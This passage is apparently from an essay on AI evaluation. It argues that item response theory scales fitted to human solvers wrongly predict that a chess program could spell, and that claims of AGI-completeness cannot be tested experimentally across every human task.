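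An item response model would predict that a system good at chess can also spell. If chess had difficulty 4 and spelling had difficulty 0, a player who succeeded at chess 73 per cent of the time would have ability 5, and the formula would give that player a 99 per cent chance of correcting the spelling in a sentence. This may be about right for human grandmasters, but a chess program could not do the spelling task at all.

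The prediction fails because a scale ranks tasks by how often a particular group of solvers succeeds at them, and the program is unlike the solvers in that group. Completeness means that solving one task solves the rest, so it requires a procedure that works with any solver, however narrow. The experimental test at least supplies such a procedure, but it can cover only the solvers and tasks that someone has tried, while a claim of AGI-completeness covers every task humans can do.
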